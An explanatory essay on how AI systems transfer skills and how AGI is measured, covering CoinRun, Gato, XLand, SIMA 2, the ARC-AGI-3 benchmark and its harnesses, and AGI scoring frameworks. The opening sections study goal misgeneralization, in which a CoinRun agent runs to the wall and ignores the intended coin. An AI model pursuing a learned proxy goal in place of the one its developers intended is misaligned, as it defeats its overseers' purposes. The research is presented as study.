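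*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's score is weak evidence of even partial success, because an agent that runs right will often bump into the coin by accident. It may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was visible behind the agent.

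In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found evidence that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, so "ignored" may be the wrong word. They also let agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved performance, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made a mistake.

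Whether this counts as transfer depends on what the tester scores. The agent's ability to run and jump carried over to the new levels, which is transfer by any ordinary definition, but its success at the intended task was barely above the baseline. A single score would hide either the agent's skill or its wrong goal, so it seems best to record both the share of levels in which it reaches the end alive and the share in which it gets the coin.

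You could object that the agent did nothing wrong, since nothing in its training indicated that the coin was the goal. A person would probably have guessed, but only because she had seen coins in other games. The objection is fair, and it suggests changing the training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. Training on 100,000 levels with the coin in a fixed position had not produced this behavior.

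### From one game to another

New CoinRun levels come from the same generator as the old ones, so success on them is only local generalisation. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) tested transfer to new tasks with Gato, a single DeepMind network that captioned images, chatted, played Atari games and controlled a robot arm. Gato's developers left four tasks out of training, then gave a smaller version of the network a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared several kinds of earlier training, much as in the boat example.

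| New task | Trained on everything | Trained on similar tasks only | Trained on text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best | Close second | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | Some benefit |
| Atari boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

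The harm in the assembly task is called *negative transfer*. The developers suggest that text and images helped with the apples because that game's pictures look fairly natural, and that nothing helped with boxing because it looks so unlike everything else. These explanations came after the results, and four tasks are too few to test them. But the experiment does show that Gato's transfer varies from task to task.

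Gato was tested on a new stacking task with a real robot arm. All its earlier robot data showed a red object being stacked on a blue one, and the new task was to stack blue on green. After training on 500 demonstrations, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time, while a system trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Earlier training may not explain the whole difference, because adding simulated demonstrations of the new task also helped Gato, and it isn't clear that the other system had them.

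Transfer can also help a system learn a task that it can't solve at first. *Kinetix* (2024) describes an agent trained on randomly generated physics puzzles. The agent couldn't at first solve two difficult levels, about hopping and walking. After some practice on each, it completed them competently, which agents trained from scratch couldn't do consistently. On a different level, the same agent learned more slowly than one trained from scratch.

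### Agents that are told the goal

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) avoided CoinRun's ambiguity by telling their agents the goal. In XLand, their collection of simulated 3D worlds, a goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing the opponent. The final agent had trained on 700,000 games but never on capture the flag, in which each player tries to bring the other's cube back to base. It usually succeeded. An earlier version could take the cube but often couldn't find its way back to base.

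The agent had never played capture the flag, but the parts of the game were familiar. A world with no ramp to the upper floor was a harder test, because the training software always provided a way up. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues accept that the agent may simply have been throwing objects because it was stuck.

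They also report that the agent scored some reward in every test task that a person could solve. That breadth is impressive, but "some reward" is a low standard, since one lucky moment is enough. About half an hour of further training on a new task often improved the agent a great deal, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. The comparison doesn't show whether the trained agent benefited from understanding goals or just from being able to see and walk in XLand, because it didn't include an agent that had only those basic skills.

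AdA, XLand's next major agent, had to discover hidden rules by trial and error, such as that two objects vanish when they touch and leave a third in their place. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team gave AdA several attempts at each task. Its parameters stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from its memory of earlier attempts. On 30 new hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as people did, though the people complained of lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores.

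AdA's quick learning depended on 100 billion steps of earlier training, or about 420 years of play if each step is one of its observations. It also failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training, even though the training drew on 25 billion tasks.

Taylor and Stone point out that earlier training can't help people much on a task they are already good at, so a machine may appear to transfer better than people while still performing terribly. Testers who compare machines with people should therefore publish the actual scores as well as the improvement.

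### SIMA 2 and games held out of training

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a more recent test of the same idea. It is a Gemini language model trained further to play 3D games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. According to the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), the team trained it in ten environments, then tested it on games it had not trained on, including Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game first available in June 2024.

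In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, which was not built on Gemini, completed tasks in two. People who had played other games but not Minecraft or ASKA completed about 19 per cent of a sample of tasks in Minecraft and 32 per cent in ASKA on their first attempts. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent is approaching the level of a first-time player, but advises against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly. The test also ends just as people become familiar with a game, since the team reports that they learn its mechanics and layout within two or three tasks.

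ASKA is a better test than Minecraft of how the agent handles a new game, because Gemini had probably read a great deal about Minecraft. Success in Minecraft may mean that the agent could combine this written knowledge with what it had learned about controlling a character, which is also a useful kind of transfer.

The researchers also tested Gemini without the game training to find out what that training added. The small model on which SIMA 2 is based completed 3.2 per cent of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent, despite considerable work on their instructions. General knowledge of the world wasn't enough to operate in these games. But this comparison used the ten environments from SIMA 2's training, so it doesn't measure transfer to ASKA. Measuring that would require ASKA scores for plain Gemini and for a copy trained on unrelated actions, such as filling in spreadsheets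 with a mouse.

The team also let SIMA 2 practise in realistic city scenes created by Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds. The agent learned from scores that Gemini models gave its attempts, using a scale the researchers had calibrated against human preferences. After this practice, it improved on most test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. This is transfer between settings that look quite different, though the tasks in both mostly involved navigation. Scores from human judges would be more convincing, since one version of Gemini was scoring another.

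### Gains and losses in language models

Training in one area can damage a model's abilities elsewhere. The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on code, mathematics and science and compared its scores with those of the Gemini model it started from. The changes are relative to the Gemini model's score, so −10 per cent would mean a fall from 50 to 45.

| Subject | After imitating recorded play | After further reinforcement learning |
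|---|---|---|
| Code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, and perhaps they are, since other researchers have found that training only on actions can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. The team mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the game data to prevent this. Even so, a model that scored 60 in mathematics before the training would score about 51 afterwards. Testing SIMA 2 only on games would therefore overestimate its overall gain, because it became more capable across games but lost some ability elsewhere.

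Mathematics is a more common training material because developers often treat it as a proxy for general reasoning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 open-weight reasoning models that do well at mathematics. The researchers tested them on other reasoning tasks, including science questions, coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Improvement in mathematics carried over to other areas in only some of the models.

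The researchers propose a Transferability Index to measure this. A simple version would divide a model's relative gain in another subject by its relative gain in mathematics. If training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60 (a gain of 50 per cent) and its science score from 50 to 55 (10 per cent), the result is 0.2. A negative result would mean the model got better at mathematics and worse at science.

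The mixed results are a good reason not to treat a high mathematics score as evidence of generality. They are weaker evidence about why some models transfer and others don't, because models from different developers differ in many ways at once. To find the cause, researchers would have to start with one model, vary one part of its training, and compare the results with a copy given an equal amount of unrelated practice. Otherwise, a model might improve in science just because it learned to write out more steps.

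### If training covers nearly everything

A company that wants software to do its accounts may care only whether the results are right. If a system's training covered every job that people pay for, it could do all of them without transfer. On this view, people need transfer because their lives are short, and a machine trained on nearly everything can do without it.

This is a serious objection, and tests of familiar tasks can't answer it. Let $p$ be a system's success rate on kinds of task that its training covered and $q$ its rate on other kinds. If a share $c$ of the test consists of covered kinds, the system's expected score is

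$$S = cp + (1 - c)q$$

Suppose system A has excellent coverage but transfers badly, while system B is slightly worse on familiar tasks and transfers well.

| | Success on familiar kinds | Success on unfamiliar kinds | Score if 95% of the test is familiar | Score if none of it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 10% | 86% | 10% |
| System B | 86% | 80% | 86% | 80% |

The first test can't distinguish the two systems, however many questions it has. A tester has to lower $c$ by finding tasks that neither system's training covered.

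The objection seems right for work that stays the same, and system A would be a good purchase for that work. But a new tax law or new software creates tasks that were in nobody's training data, and the company would then have to wait for the developer to retrain system A. AdA's failure to use one object to move another also suggests that a very large collection of tasks can still omit something people find easy.

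Broader training coverage can also improve transfer. CoinRun agents got better at new levels as the number of training levels grew, and AdA did better on new tasks when its developers enlarged the training pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion. Memorising answers becomes less useful as variety increases, so a system does better to learn something that applies to all the cases. A model trained on nearly everything may transfer well for that reason. But the training has to vary in the right respect, which it didn't when the coin was in the same place in all 100,000 CoinRun levels.

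For the largest models, testers can't run the experiment that would show how much of a model's performance comes from training data that covered the task. Gato's developers could leave out four tasks and train small versions again. To do the same for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have to remove everything related to a task from a vast body of training data, including every passing mention, and then pay to train the model again. Outside testers can measure how well Astra does in a newly made environment, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, but they have no copy of Astra without its earlier training to compare it with.

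## Measuring how well a system learns unfamiliar games

Outside testers can't remove anything from a model's training, but they can build new tasks and measure how much practice the model needs to master them. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released a test of this kind called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of 135 small video games, and players get no instructions about what the controls do, what the rules are or how to win.

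The earlier tests in the series used grid puzzles. People took about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the new test, gives two reasons for moving to games. First, developers can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the reasoning that worked, so the model hardly has to adapt to the real puzzles. Second, grid puzzles give the solver all the information at the start, whereas people in an unfamiliar setting usually have to look for it.

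### What a player has to do

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers wanted to test four abilities, and the public game cd82 involves all of them. In it, the player turns a container and uses it to apply paint.

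| Ability | What it means in cd82 |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Pressing keys to find out what each one does |
| Modelling | Working out that the container's direction decides where the paint goes |
| Goal-setting | Guessing that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner |
| Planning and execution | Choosing a sequence of turns and dips, and changing it if the result is wrong |

The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have without schooling. It includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". This reduces the advantage a model gets from training on most of the internet, but doesn't eliminate it, because the training data may also describe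 thousands of other games.

To keep the games different, the designers compared the programs that would solve them. For example, if two games each take 200 lines of code to solve, but a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, the games probably share too much. The designers also required that random play not beat any level after the introduction in a million steps.

Only 25 of the games are public. Like ARC-AGI-2, the test has semi-private and fully private sets, here with 55 games each. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. This addresses a weakness of the older tests, whose hidden puzzles closely resembled the published ones.

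About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had not seen the game before and had one attempt at it, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people had independently finished every level.

### Scoring one level

The score compares the number of actions a system uses with the number people used. It ignores thinking, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system finishes it in $a$ actions, its score for the level is

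$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions. A system that takes 25 actions scores $(20/25)^2$, or 64 per cent. One that takes 40 actions scores 25 per cent, because squaring the ratio penalises waste heavily. To save money, the testers stop each attempt at five times the human baseline. Here that is 100 actions, which scores 4 per cent.

A system that finds a ten-action solution has a ratio of 2, which the cap reduces to 1.15. Squaring this gives a level score of 132 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* describes 115 per cent as the highest possible level score, which doesn't match its formula. The difference can affect a game's total only when a system plays some levels faster than the baseline and others more slowly, because the total can't exceed 100 per cent.

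The game's score is an average in which later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has $n$ levels and the system completes the first $k$, then

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

where $S_l$ is zero for any level the system doesn't finish. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. A system that completes the first four levels can therefore score at most 10/21, or 48 per cent, however quickly it played them. The final result is the average over all the games.

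In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline in this formula and raised the cap above 100 per cent. The baseline had been the second-best tester's action count. In at least one level, a player who made an unlucky early choice could no longer match the best count, however well she played afterwards. The baseline is now the median action count among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number did. The higher cap lets a strong player make up for a poor result on one level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

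### How people can score both 100 and 48 per cent

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claims that humans score 100 per cent on the new test and frontier AI scores 0.26 per cent. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 100 per cent means that at least two people finished each game, partly because ARC Prize revised or discarded the games that people found too hard. It doesn't describe how a typical person performs. In ARC Prize's data on the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

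OpenAI's figure of 48 per cent is an average score, so it includes partial credit for unfinished games and deductions for slow play. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low human figure, but its estimate fits the completion rates. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than about six minutes, so the people who failed might have done better with more patience.

The median baseline is harder to match than a median of all players would be, because it includes only those who completed the level. Most people didn't complete the hard levels, and the baseline for the last level of bp35 comes from two players. A score of 100 per cent therefore means playing every level about as efficiently as the typical person who finished it, which few individuals could do across all the games.

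### From under 1 per cent to Astra

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model scored above 1 per cent on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25 per cent under the original formula, which an April revision of the formula raised to 0.50 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

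The recordings of earlier models help explain their low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and the models' reasoning. Researchers used AI coding tools to compare the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what followed from it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key turned the container, and by step 6 it had observed another key apply paint, but it never combined these into a plan to point the container the right way and then dip it.

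Models also mistook the games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which involves combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout. This looks like negative transfer from games in its training data.

A model could win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. Judged on that level alone, it would have seemed to be learning well. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept using a version of its old theory and never recovered.

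Some of these failures may have come from the test software. GPT-5.5 kept changing its guess about what kind of game it was playing, and in one game it guessed Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Losing its reasoning after every move could cause this, and OpenAI later found that ARC Prize's software was discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in this way. But this doesn't explain Opus's failures well, because Opus usually settled on a wrong theory and stuck to it.

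### Astra's notes and action counts

Astra wrote down its model of each game in its own compact notation. In a game called s5i5, some coloured parts change length and others rotate. One of Astra's notes recorded the level, how far a part had turned and the lengths of several others. Another listed a plan to extend part 8 to length 3, retract part 10 to length 2, then shorten part 8 to length 1. A third matched each operation to the coordinates of the control that performs it. In a different game, Astra recorded the turn number, its position, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

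These notes connect what the controls do to what the player wants to happen, a connection that was missing from Opus's play in cd82. They also drop nearly everything else, reducing a picture of 4,096 cells to a line or two. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise and much denser. It published examples without counting how often such notes came before a success, so the examples are better evidence of how Astra plays than of why it wins.

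The action counts are firmer evidence. In a run at its highest reasoning setting with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to finish the games.

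However, the human players had little reason to use fewer actions. ARC Prize paid them for finishing games, they had about 20 minutes, and pressing a key to see what happened was often quicker than thinking about it. Astra didn't know its actions would be counted either, but it could reason at length before each one. The result therefore shows that Astra needed less experience of the games than successful human players did, but not that it needed less thought.

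### Searching without understanding the game

A program can also make progress in these games by systematic search. It builds a graph, a map in which each screen it has seen is a point and each action is a line from one point to another. When an action leads back to a familiar screen, the program tries something else. This wastes fewer moves than random play, but the map contains nothing about screens the program hasn't reached.

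In a hypothetical level, a door opens only if 12 switches match a row of 12 lamps. The switches have $2^{12}$, or 4,096, possible settings. A player who sees the connection needs at most 12 actions, while a search program that doesn't use the lamps would try about 2,000 settings on average. If the program were allowed to finish, its score for the level with a baseline of 12 actions would be $(12/2{,}000)^2$, or less than 0.004 per cent, but ARC Prize would stop it after 60 actions. It would also have to start a new map on the next level.

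In the summer of 2025, before the full release, ARC Prize held a competition with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 per cent. It used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, so that it could avoid useless ones. Blind Squirrel, which built a graph from the screens it observed, came second with 6.71 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination. Both scored higher than the leading language models of March 2026, but the comparison means little because the competition used different games, and only three of them.

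Search can therefore complete some levels, but it can't easily match human action counts. This is the main reason for counting actions as well as wins, and it makes Astra's low counts hard to attribute to lucky exploration.

### The two harnesses

ARC Prize calls its own software the Standard harness and the other one the Provider Adapter. Both present the same games and carry out the actions the model chooses, but they differ in what the model can remember. The table is based on OpenAI's description of the Standard harness in July and ARC Prize's account of the adapter in September.

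| Stage | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Before a move | The model receives the current screen, recent moves and its own earlier notes | The model also has its earlier private reasoning |
| After a move | The harness keeps the model's visible reply and deletes its private reasoning | The developer's system keeps both, in a form ARC Prize can't read |
| When the record gets too long | The harness deletes the oldest messages | The developer's system condenses the earlier record and continues (*compaction*) |

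Deletion of old messages can start early in a game. In July the limit was 175,000 characters, and a screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 screens, and fewer if a move set off an animation. The baseline for a single level can be longer than that. Under the Standard harness, a model therefore has to write down anything it will need later, which may be why Astra's notes were so useful to it.

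These are Astra's results on the 55 semi-private games, grouped by how much private reasoning ARC Prize asked the model to do. The table omits a setting between "high" and "max".

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
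| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Memory mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and reasoning at "none" than with the Standard harness and reasoning at "max". It isn't clear why, since a model that does no private reasoning should have none to save. Either the "none" setting still allows some reasoning, or the handling of long records has a large effect by itself. The adapter also cost less in every row, probably because saved conclusions don't have to be worked out again on every turn.

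OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers were puzzled that a model which had finished Pokémon FireRed could hardly play these simpler games. They noticed that the Standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so they reran the public games with that reasoning kept and compaction turned on, as in OpenAI's own products. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only one figure for the two changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also ran the test itself, on the public games, which are easier and which ARC Prize refuses to use for official scores.

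### Which harness is fairer

ARC Prize has defended the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, so differences in score come from the models. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, without special software to manage its memory.

The first argument is sound, and ignoring it caused much of the confusion at Astra's launch. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. It gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

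ARC Prize's second argument is weaker. A person who lost her train of thought after every move and kept only her notes would probably do badly too, but nobody would conclude that she couldn't learn. The human testers kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter allows a closer comparison with them, although a computer's record is more exact than human memory.

The main objection to any harness is that its builders may have put their own knowledge of the games into it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game. On bp35, a game the harness's builders hadn't seen, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The harness had therefore improved the model's skill at one game without making it more general.

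OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. Chollet made the same distinction when OpenAI published its experiment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports and labels both results. The Standard scores are better for ranking models, while the adapter scores deserve more weight when comparing Astra with people.

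Even Astra's lower score, 62.7 per cent on the hidden games, is probably above the average tester's. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48 per cent on the public games, and ARC Prize considers the hidden games harder for people as well. The comparison relies on OpenAI's estimate because nobody has published an average human score for the hidden games.

### When the model can write programs

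ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. Astra built a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict where patrols would move. Another program checked these predictions against what happened on the screen.

This is good evidence of modelling, because anyone can check a program's prediction of the next screen against the actual one. But it is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people, because the human testers could not run code and had nothing to write on. ARC Prize says the PRO-LONG results describe the model and its tools together. A person with a programming environment and enough time might also use very few actions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

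Smaller models can play this way too. In June 2026, a 27-billion-parameter open model that treats each game as a programming problem won a prize for the best open-source entry. Its makers at Tufa Labs told ARC Prize (2026) that the model did better when it improvised than when it used tools they had built by hand.

The official harnesses give models no tools, but ARC Prize can't see what happens on a developer's servers, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that models might use tools there. The Standard harness also lets a model keep written notes, which people couldn't do, so neither harness matches human conditions exactly. People had the advantage of seeing the games as coloured pictures, while the models received them as text.

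The score also leaves out differences in cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. AI prices tend to fall, so this may not matter for long, but the number of actions alone is not a full measure of efficiency.

### What the result leaves open

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet said in spring 2026 that any rapid improvement on the games would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within six months. ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI. It pointed out that the games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Much of ordinary life, such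 as running a café, is less predictable and has no definite end.

The games may not have been really new to Astra, since developers had been able to study the format and build practice games since the 2025 preview. ARC Prize wants its official scores to cover only systems that nobody has prepared specially for the test, but it cannot inspect a company's training. ARC Prize doesn't mention this question in its analysis of Astra, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything that answers it.

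If Astra had never practised on such games, its score is strong evidence of broad generalisation. If it had played many of them, the result may be closer to that of the CoinRun agents, which did well on new levels after training on thousands of similar ones. The hidden games have different mechanics from the public ones, so practice should help less than it did with the puzzles. Astra's notation doesn't show whether it had practised, because a model could have learned to write such notes by playing similar games.

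Other companies caught up quickly. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent on 13 October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent on 17 November. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness for each result, but it lists Astra at 99.95 per cent, so that entry must come from the Provider Adapter. Such fast improvement at three companies could mean that their models had reached a similar level of general ability, or that all three had started training on games like these.

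Some models that do well on grid puzzles fail at the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and their ARC-AGI-2 scores were two points apart. On the games, Sonnet scored 72.44 per cent and Inkling 2.55 per cent. Unless the harnesses explain most of that gap, the games test something that the puzzles don't.

ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best models from each other, and ARC Prize had listed no results for a successor by 20 November. The organization says it is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. Counting actions will be less useful for these tests, because it only works on levels that somebody has already finished.

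## Combining the evidence into a verdict

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game in few actions, but not whether it can follow a conversation or remember next week what it learned today. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. A judge therefore has to combine many results, and judges who agree on the results can still reach different verdicts if they combine them differently.

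### Ten domains with equal weight

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they borrow the structure of human intelligence tests, starting from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and each of those into narrower ones.

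The framework has ten domains, each worth up to 10 points. A system that gets all 100 points is an AGI by this definition.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
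| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding a rule, or working out what someone else believes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding a short list in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a correction later on | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
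| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has a *jagged profile*, with very high scores in some abilities and very low scores in others. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, so its total of 57 describes almost none of its abilities well.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, which is reasonable, but other weights would give other totals. GPT-5 would score 50 per cent if the three memory domains counted double, and 66 per cent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double instead.

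The choice of domains also affects the verdict. Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten parts, but they are different. They include learning, attention and social cognition (Fortune, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues test the ability to work out what other people are thinking only as one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, so a model that is poor at understanding people would lose few points on their test.

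A single total score works better for people than for machines. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so someone with full marks in mathematics can probably remember a story the next day. But developers can train a model heavily on mathematics without improving its memory at all.

The framework's main advantage is that it identifies what a system lacks. It also has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can check the abilities by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for a particular test, but two testers could give the same model different scores.

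As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra's launch results can't replace the missing scores because they come from different tests, but they suggest that its profile has changed. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 92.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a computer screen, compared with 76.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But ScreenSpot-Pro covers only one kind of visual processing, and OpenAI's results include no test of whether Astra remembers a story days later.

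### A stricter average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a system make up for having no memory by being excellent at mathematics. He proposes a family of averages in which a number, $p$, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of domains. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Low scores count for more as $p$ falls. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. As $p$ approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

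GPT-5's domain scores give:

$$\text{Arithmetic mean} = \frac{0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3}{10} = 0.57$$

$$\text{Geometric mean} = (0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3)^{1/10} = 0$$

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with one millionth, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean to about 15 per cent. (He reports 16, because he uses slightly different scores with an arithmetic mean of 58.) His *coherence measure* is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1:

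$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

Fourati's average puts GPT-5 24 per cent of the way to AGI and GPT-4 7 per cent. The ordinary average puts GPT-5 more than halfway there, although both calculations start from essentially the same test results.

Much of that difference depends on the one millionth used in place of GPT-5's zero for memory storage. Fourati describes this value as too small to affect the scores, which is true only of the scores above zero. With 1 per cent instead, the geometric mean would be 39 per cent and the coherence measure about 36. A tester who sees a model fail every memory question can't tell whether its real ability is one in a hundred or one in a million, so this part of the result is close to arbitrary.

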